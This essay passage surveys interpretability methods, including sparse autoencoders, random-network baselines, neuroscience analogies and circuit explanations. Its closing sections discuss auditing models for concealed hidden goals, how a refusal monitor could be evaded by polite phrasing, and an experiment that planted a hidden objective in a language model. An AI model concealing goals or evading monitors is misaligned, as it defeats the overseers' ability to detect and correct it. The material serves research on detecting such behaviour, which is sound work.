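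An analyst who reads only the entries' labels and strengths will conclude that the model has seven unrelated categories. Their separation is an artefact, and the analyst will miss the circle that the model uses for its arithmetic.

The analyst must find the seven entries for the days among tens of thousands before recovering the circle from the angles. Grouping entries that point in similar directions can miss them, because the average cosine between one day and the other six is −1/6, lower than the near-zero cosines between unrelated entries.

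### Curves cut into pieces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this problem in a real language model. They say an SAE *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries can reconstruct every point on it. The alternatives are *shattering*, where different entries cover different parts, as in the seven-day example, and *dilution*, where many overlapping entries contribute to the reconstruction and no small group is enough.

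The SAE captured 48 artificial manifolds, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips, best when it used about four entries at a time. The researchers then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, and none captured the model's manifolds compactly. Adding entries kept improving the reconstructions well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupied, which is a sign of dilution.

Entries were active only along certain parts of a manifold, much like neurons with tuning curves. Entries for days responded to particular days. Some entries for years followed the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A physiologist who found similar cells would probably call them decade cells and might never suspect a continuous timeline.

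To find out which entries belonged together, the researchers took the three best entries for each of three variables: colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction didn't group them correctly. Patterns of joint activity worked better, especially with an Ising model, a statistical tool from physics that estimates how much one entry's activity directly raises or lowers the chance that another is active. The seven-day example suggests why. Its entries are never active together, and this mutual exclusion identifies them as a group. It doesn't reveal the order of the days, which can then be found from the angles.

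The test covered only nine entries, but when the researchers applied the method to a whole dictionary, it recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. They still regard grouping entries this way as a workaround, because entries with mixed selectivity blur the patterns of joint activity.

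It is less certain that the days form a continuous circle. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activity gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly, but mixing two unrelated directions could also produce a gradual change. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring, and examines the same model on sentences that are uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Days further apart give a sharper test of whether activity follows the circle or cuts straight across it. The midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is still 0.90 of the radius from the centre, but for days three apart it is only 0.22.

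Character counts have no natural categories, which makes the role of the SAE easier to see. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text. The model receives text in chunks called tokens, so it has to track their lengths to count characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the count along curved manifolds, which families of SAE entries cut into discrete pieces. They compare these entries to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

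T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* followed the same approach in openly available models and found entries whose activity rises to a peak at a particular position in the line and then falls. Automatically generated labels often missed these entries' role in counting. An entry that peaks 40 characters into a line is active for whatever words are there, so a label based on those words will probably describe the words rather than the position.

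### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs found a network's own features, two SAEs trained the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other to make the overall match as close as possible, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

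Two SAEs with about 32,000 entries each, trained with different seeds on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their entries. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 entries each shared 30 per cent. The share of unmatched entries fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's entries still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses many features that an analyst could have understood. SAEs trained with ReLU and the penalty on strength agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

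Manifolds could cause some of this disagreement. Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on a circle, and so can the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. If two SAEs learned these two sets, they would describe the circle equally well, but each direction's best match in the other set would have a cosine of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. Bhalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the instability of SAEs. Even if this explanation is right, an analyst who names the three directions would be naming a product of the random seed.

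The size of the dictionary also affects which features an SAE finds. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of 768 to 98,304 entries, all trained on GPT-2, by moving entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some entries duplicated what the smaller SAE already had and made its reconstructions worse. Others improved the reconstructions because they captured something the smaller SAE had missed. In one SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size.

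Larger dictionaries were more complete, but their entries were not basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it could break many of them into parts. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, was a combination of entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the correct original entry from five options 73 per cent of the time.

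But this second SAE is also trained to use sparse combinations, so it may have imposed structure of its own. It also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The "Einstein" direction may merely be similar to the directions for related ideas. Either way, the analyst chooses the number of entries, and that choice changes which units the analyst finds.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that a network builds its activity from a fixed set of sparse features, which they call *atoms*, and prove that under certain conditions larger SAEs recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Many entries in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one. In two models that convert text to vectors for uses such as search, about 70 per cent of the entries in 4,096-entry SAEs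 had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.

They also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the entries matched across collections, compared with at most 15 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent, of principal components. Principal component analysis was applied to the same pairs of collections, so its low match rate shows that using the same method on both doesn't by itself guarantee agreement.

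These figures can be reconciled with Paulo and Belrose's. Seventy per cent of 4,096 entries is about 2,900, or only 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. The common features could be stable while most of the rare ones depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, and that the entries active least often tended to be unshared.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also offer an explanation for *feature splitting*, in which a broad entry in a small SAE breaks into narrower ones in a larger SAE. In one of their models, the entry for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, because entries for letter pairs such as "ab" represented some of those words instead. Its accuracy recovered in still larger SAEs, but those could also use more entries at a time. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many, the dip disappeared. Splitting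 may therefore come largely from forcing the code to be too sparse. This fits the "blue square" example, where the SAE learned a composite entry only because using it made the code sparser than using two separate ones.

### Known concepts

An unstable dictionary could still be useful, just as a prosthetic arm can work without a correct theory of motor cortex. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE entries with ordinary probes of the same model's activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE classifiers did not beat the ordinary probes, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

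Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reached a similar result the same year with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at getting a model to include a chosen concept in a fluent reply. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

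An SAE can't add information to the activations, but it was reasonable to hope that it would make the information easier to extract, particularly from a few examples. The tests with scarce data were a fair way to check this.

Steering is also difficult because an entry has a fixed direction in the layer where the SAE was trained but not necessarily a fixed effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this effect in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one entry at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next word changed. If an entry only turned one concept up or down, these changes would point in roughly the same direction in every context.

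SAE entries almost never had one steady direction of effect. Of the 239 entries the researchers selected that were active during tasks such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating, only three did. Among 10,632 entries linked to the countries of cities and active in enough contexts to judge, only 25 did. More of the country entries, 14 to 36 per cent depending on the type of SAE, had effects confined to a few dimensions.

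Removing nine of these entries from one TopK SAE still reduced accuracy on a task from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine similarly active entries left it at 94 per cent on average. An entry that helps the model copy should make "apple" more likely in one sentence and "car" more likely in another. Its effect should therefore vary, and "copying" may be a good description of it. But nobody can turn that description into a single direction that makes the model produce a particular word.

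### Unknown concepts

The tests of detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are the wrong tool for these tasks and should be used to find unknown concepts instead. Probing requires labels and prompting requires a request, but an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without either, and the analyst can search the list for ones that answer a question. A concept counts as unknown here if the analyst could not have named it in advance as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise.

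The best evidence comes from work by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses about text, such as what makes people click on a headline. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the texts, selected the SAE entries that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, sorting the texts by topic, or using the original vectors. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The comparison with the original vectors matters most because it isolates the SAE's contribution.

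SAEs have also revealed unexpected steps inside language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a closely related method to study a model as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". An entry for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had chosen the rhyme in advance, and interventions supported this. The researchers did not compare the method with alternatives, so their results are weaker evidence that an SAE was necessary than that the model chose the rhyme early. Arora's circuits suggest that neurons can sometimes be used instead.

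Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that discovery can tolerate unreliable entries. Suppose an entry seems to stand for headlines about protest but misses a third of them. A detector built on it would miss them too, but a researcher looking for hypotheses can label the headlines directly, check whether protest predicts clicks, and discard the SAE.

This protects well against substitution and artefacts, since a false lead should fail the later check. It helps less with omission, because a researcher can check only the concepts on the list. An auditor might search a dictionary for signs that a model is concealing something, without knowing what form those signs would take. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend this kind of use. But if the relevant signal has a strength below *λ*/2, the penalty will have removed it before the search begins.

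## Testing whether a finding belongs to the system or to the method

An auditor who finds no sign of concealment in a dictionary can't tell from the dictionary whether the sparsity penalty removed it. To learn more, she could run the same search on a network in which a colleague has planted a concealed goal. She could also search a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to see whether suspicious entries still turn up. If she had two explanations of the same network, she could look for an observation on which they disagree.

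| Test | What the analyst knows beforehand | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A system with a known mechanism | The right answer | Omission, substitution and artefact |
| A system with nothing to find | That any finding is false | Artefact, and substitution when the input gets credit as something learned |
| Rival explanations of one system | Where their predictions differ | Substitution and omission |

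### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, from single transistors to whole instructions. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 transistors without noise. As "behaviours" they used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, although the simulator was too slow to run them past startup.

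In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 transistors carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need while starting and another doesn't. A physiologist with similar results from a brain might label the cells "Donkey Kong cells", naming them after the game instead of the operation they perform. Jonas and Kording point out that the lesions would have been more informative if each behaviour had used a single operation, which is very hard to arrange in an animal.

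The researchers also treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared every transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak. Yet none of the five they plotted was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

Population analysis did somewhat better. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real signals that the chip needs. But the components didn't reveal the adder, the registers that hold numbers, or the cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, and these omissions include most of what an engineering student learns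 about a processor.

A chip is in many ways a poor model of a brain. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and removing one rarely eliminates a behavior. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains. I think they conclude this too quickly, because averaging over many units may work better on a noisy system with many spare parts than on a chip. However, the differences don't justify inferring a unit's function from a strong tuning curve. That inference fails on the chip, so a physiologist who relies on it needs a reason to think it works on brains.

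### Networks with known contents

Jonas and Kording judged whether their results amounted to a satisfying understanding, which is hard to score. AI researchers can build networks that allow a stricter test. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, such as one that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". Researchers know which components carry out each step, so they can check whether a circuit-finding method is right about every connection. Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested their automatic method, ACDC, on two Tracr networks and recovered the circuits.

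Compiled networks are unusual in keeping each variable in its own part of the activation space, so they favour methods that assume this separation. Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers to follow a known circuit and to limit the effect of components outside it on the output. The resulting weights are more realistic, but the algorithm is still designed by a person.

To test SAEs, researchers need known features more than known circuits. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct average number of active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry's direction.

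When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active entries per batch instead of per input, recovered 3 of the 3,200. This is a little surprising, because the true number of active features varied from input to input, which BatchTopK allows but TopK doesn't. The researchers suggest that TopK's stricter limit left training with fewer alternative solutions.

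In a more realistic version, some features were common and the rarest appeared about once in 300,000 inputs. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common. The reconstruction score therefore did not reveal that one dictionary had found several times as many features as another. A feature present in one input out of 100,000 contributes a thousandth as much to the average squared error as an equally strong feature present in one out of 100, so learning it during training reduces the error very little.

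These features occurred independently and had random directions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. But a trained network might also make recovery easier by reducing interference between the directions of features that often occur together.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The explanation was multiple testing. An analyst who tests 1,000 places in a brain with no relevant activity, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false positive each time, will get about 50 false positives.

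*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check, with randomised networks in place of the fish. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough, because a random network can produce effects that are genuinely larger than chance. The proposed test runs the whole method on *B* randomised networks and counts how many, *k*, score at least as well as the real one. The *p*-value is

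(1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which six match or beat the real one, it is 7/101, or about 0.07.

The researchers used this test on probes trained to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes of 100 randomised BERTs. A randomised network still tends to give "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, so a probe can learn which reviews contain which words. The accuracy of these probes is therefore poor evidence that BERT has a code for sentiment, though it may still have one.

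The right baseline depends on the question. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia 160M. The researchers kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the apparent map was therefore already in the word vectors. Randomising those too would have hidden how much they contributed. Other baselines randomise different things. The control tasks discussed earlier randomise the labels instead of the network, and the artificial recordings used to test rotations in motor cortex keep some statistics of the data and randomise the rest.

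Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the equivalent test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described what activated each of 100 entries from an SAE. To score the descriptions, the researchers marked words in new passages and asked a language model, given only the description, whether those words activated the entry.

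Entries from trained and random networks scored about equally well. As a control, the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, so no entry could respond consistently to a word. Scores for this control were much lower, which shows the scoring test can detect some failures.

Many entries in the random networks responded to a single word or part of a word. One entry responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was about "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Anyone who read only the description would think the random network had a concept of authority.

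*Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method. Entries that respond to a single word are the easiest to predict, so a dictionary full of them can get a high average score. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had already tried an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-word entries and others they couldn't make sense of.

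Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in deeper layers of trained networks, as it should if those layers represent more abstract things, but not in random networks. They conclude that the average score is a poor test of whether an SAE has found anything a network learned, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing. I think this conclusion is right, and it greatly weakens any SAE result that rests mainly on such scores.

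Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network but made part of the SAE random. In their most successful baseline, each entry's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The baseline's entries scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE's. The baseline also worked about as well as the ordinary SAE for changing facts in the model's answers, such as which country Paris is in.

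However, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in the model, Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this baseline is far from random. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained was 0.58 instead of 0.85, and the fact-changing score was about 0.6 instead of 0.73. The strongest evidence against the usual tests comes from the one that finds the single entry that best detects a given concept. On that test, an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE. Among more than 70,000 entries, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

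### Place cells in a network that recognises objects

Many neuroscientists regard the place cells of the hippocampus, and nearby cells that respond to head direction or to walls, as parts of a mental map. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for similar units in networks without such a map.

Researchers placed a simulated animal in a virtual room and recorded what it saw in 24 directions from each of 289 positions. They fed these images to networks designed to recognise objects, then classified the networks' units using neuroscientists' criteria for spatial cells. Many units met the criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and many combined place and direction as real hippocampal cells do. Linear decoders could also recover the animal's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall. Networks with random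 weights gave similar results.

The researchers then removed the most place-like units and retrained the decoder for position. It did about as well as it did when they removed the same number of units at random. They got similar results for the other cell types. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which units carried spatial information.

Part of this result was predictable. Nearby positions have similar views, so the images already contain information about the animal's position, and even random layers will preserve much of it. Removing units from a decoder also can't show whether an animal needs its place cells to navigate. But the experiment does show that place-like units are weak evidence that a system was built or trained for navigation.

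The criteria for classifying units can also affect how many of a given type researchers find. *Grid cells* fire at many places arranged in a triangular pattern, and researchers identify them by scoring how regular the pattern is. In the network described in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, 58 units counted as grid-like at a threshold of 0.3, and 542 did at a threshold of 0.1.

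Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, still interpret grid cells as a precise code for *path integration*, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. Random image networks don't refute this interpretation, because evidence other than the shape of the cells' responses can support it. For example, Torkel Hafting and colleagues found in 2005 that grid cells in rats kept their pattern in the dark. A network that only processes images could not do this, because it would receive the same black image everywhere.

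### Two explanations of the same arithmetic

Researchers can use random networks to show that a method finds too much, but not to choose between two explanations of a network that has clearly learned something. That problem arose with small networks trained to combine rearrangements of a set of objects, which form what mathematicians call a *group*.

Three cards have six rearrangements. The network receives two of them, *x* and *y*, and has to give the single rearrangement *xy* that has the same effect as doing *y* and then *x*. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do this by multiplying matrices. Imagine the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every rearrangement then corresponds to turning the triangle, reflecting it or leaving it alone, and a 2 × 2 matrix *ρ* describes each of these movements. The network multiplies the matrices for *x* and *y*,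 and gives each possible answer *z* the score

tr(*ρ*(*x*)*ρ*(*y*)*ρ*(*z*)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For the right answer the movements cancel and the score is 2. For a wrong answer they leave either a reflection, which scores 0, or a turn, which scores −1.

Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a method that needs no matrix multiplication. Suppose the network has to determine whether *xy* moves the card in position 1 to position 3. It compares the position to which *y* moves that card with the position from which *x* moves a card to position 3. If *y* moves the card from 1 to 2 and *x* moves the card in 2 to 3, both positions are 2 and their difference *d* is 0. Whenever *d* is 0, *xy* must be one of the two rearrangements that move the card from 1 to 3, a set called a *coset*. Two ReLU neurons can detect this, because ReLU(*d*)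 + ReLU(−*d*) is 0 only when *d* is 0. The answers to several such questions leave only one possible rearrangement.

The two proposals are hard to separate because coset numbers are also combinations of matrix entries. If the triangle's corners are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), multiplying the first coordinate by −1 and the second by −0.58 and adding the results gives −1, 0 and 1, which are the position numbers minus 2. Chughtai's team had found that matrix entries described the networks' activity well, but they would do so under either proposal, so the fit doesn't show that the networks multiply matrices.

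More detailed measurements can distinguish a network that multiplies matrices from one that uses cosets. Most weighted sums of the matrix entries take six different values for the six rearrangements of three objects, whereas a coset number takes only three, each shared by two rearrangements. Stander's team studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and found that the inputs to individual neurons tended to share values within cosets. There is no particular reason to expect this if the networks multiply matrices. The team also checked their explanation by intervening on the networks.

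In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts captured part of the structure. In their explanation, the networks apply the matrices to a small set of vectors that the group only rearranges, as it does the triangle's corners. Cosets appear because several rearrangements move a given corner to the same place.

They also introduced a stricter test that turns an explanation into a proof that a network reaches some minimum accuracy. The proof must allow for the worst that any unexplained part could do, so an explanation that leaves out something important gives a weak guarantee. With five objects there are 120 rearrangements and 14,400 pairs to check. Proofs based on Wu's explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and took about a third as long as checking every pair. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The networks without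 a strong guarantee may work differently, or the proof may allow for worse behaviour than ever occurs.

### Several circuits that pass

More than one explanation can pass the usual tests, even in a tiny network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 by listing every candidate explanation of small networks trained on logical functions such as XOR. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

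*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two units, *A* and *B*, each copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. If they switch off *B*, the output still equals *X*, so *A* alone passes as a complete circuit. By the same test, so does *B*. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since each has one unit and the units play identical roles in the network.

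A different intervention shows which circuit is complete. Suppose *X* is 1 and the researchers set *A* to 0. If *A* were the whole circuit, the output would become 0, but it stays at 1 because *B* is still active. Setting *B* to 0 rules out the circuit with only *B* in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result, so the standard test had passed circuits that were missing a unit. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose such backup routes. Until they do, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that pass instead of choosing one. The same practice would suit SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found that changing the random seed can change most of the features in a dictionary.

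### Is a useful description good enough?

Many researchers would reply that they don't need the one true explanation. They would accept a description that predicts what a network will do on new inputs and lets people control it, even if another description worked equally well. Barez and colleagues distinguish this pragmatic approach from the ambitious one, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind defended the pragmatic approach in late 2025. They recommended choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem and judging methods by measured progress on it.

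The argument is strong when people can see the mistakes, as with a prosthetic arm or hypotheses they later test. A pragmatic standard would also have revealed some of the failures above. For example, an SAE that scores well but detects concepts worse than an ordinary probe has failed a practical test, whatever its entries represent.

A method's usefulness has to be judged against a baseline. A 5-point improvement in a safety score means little if the same method with random directions improves it by 4. The new inputs also have to separate the concept being tested from features that usually accompany it. For example, a refusal probe that actually responds to violent words will miss a polite request for help with fraud, which is the kind of request someone trying to avoid the monitor would choose. Interventions are a better test, but the two-unit network shows that they can also succeed with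 part of the mechanism missing.

The pragmatic reply is weakest when the aim is to show that something is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. Her detector finds 95 per cent of the goals encoded in a format it can read, and never raises a false alarm. If she is certain that it could read any hidden goal, a clean result lowers her estimate to

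(0.1 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6 per cent

Now suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that such a goal would be in a format the detector cannot read. The chance of missing a hidden goal becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, and the same clean result leaves a probability of about 4.6 per cent that one exists. The eightfold difference comes entirely from her assumption about the coding scheme, since the detector and its result are the same in both cases. Measuring the detector's accuracy on goals it can read does not test that assumption.

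The most direct test is to plant a goal in a model and see whether researchers can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Researchers can use such exercises to estimate how often an audit misses something, which they can't do by searching an ordinary model. But the estimate applies to deliberately trained goals, and a goal that developed unintentionally could be encoded differently.
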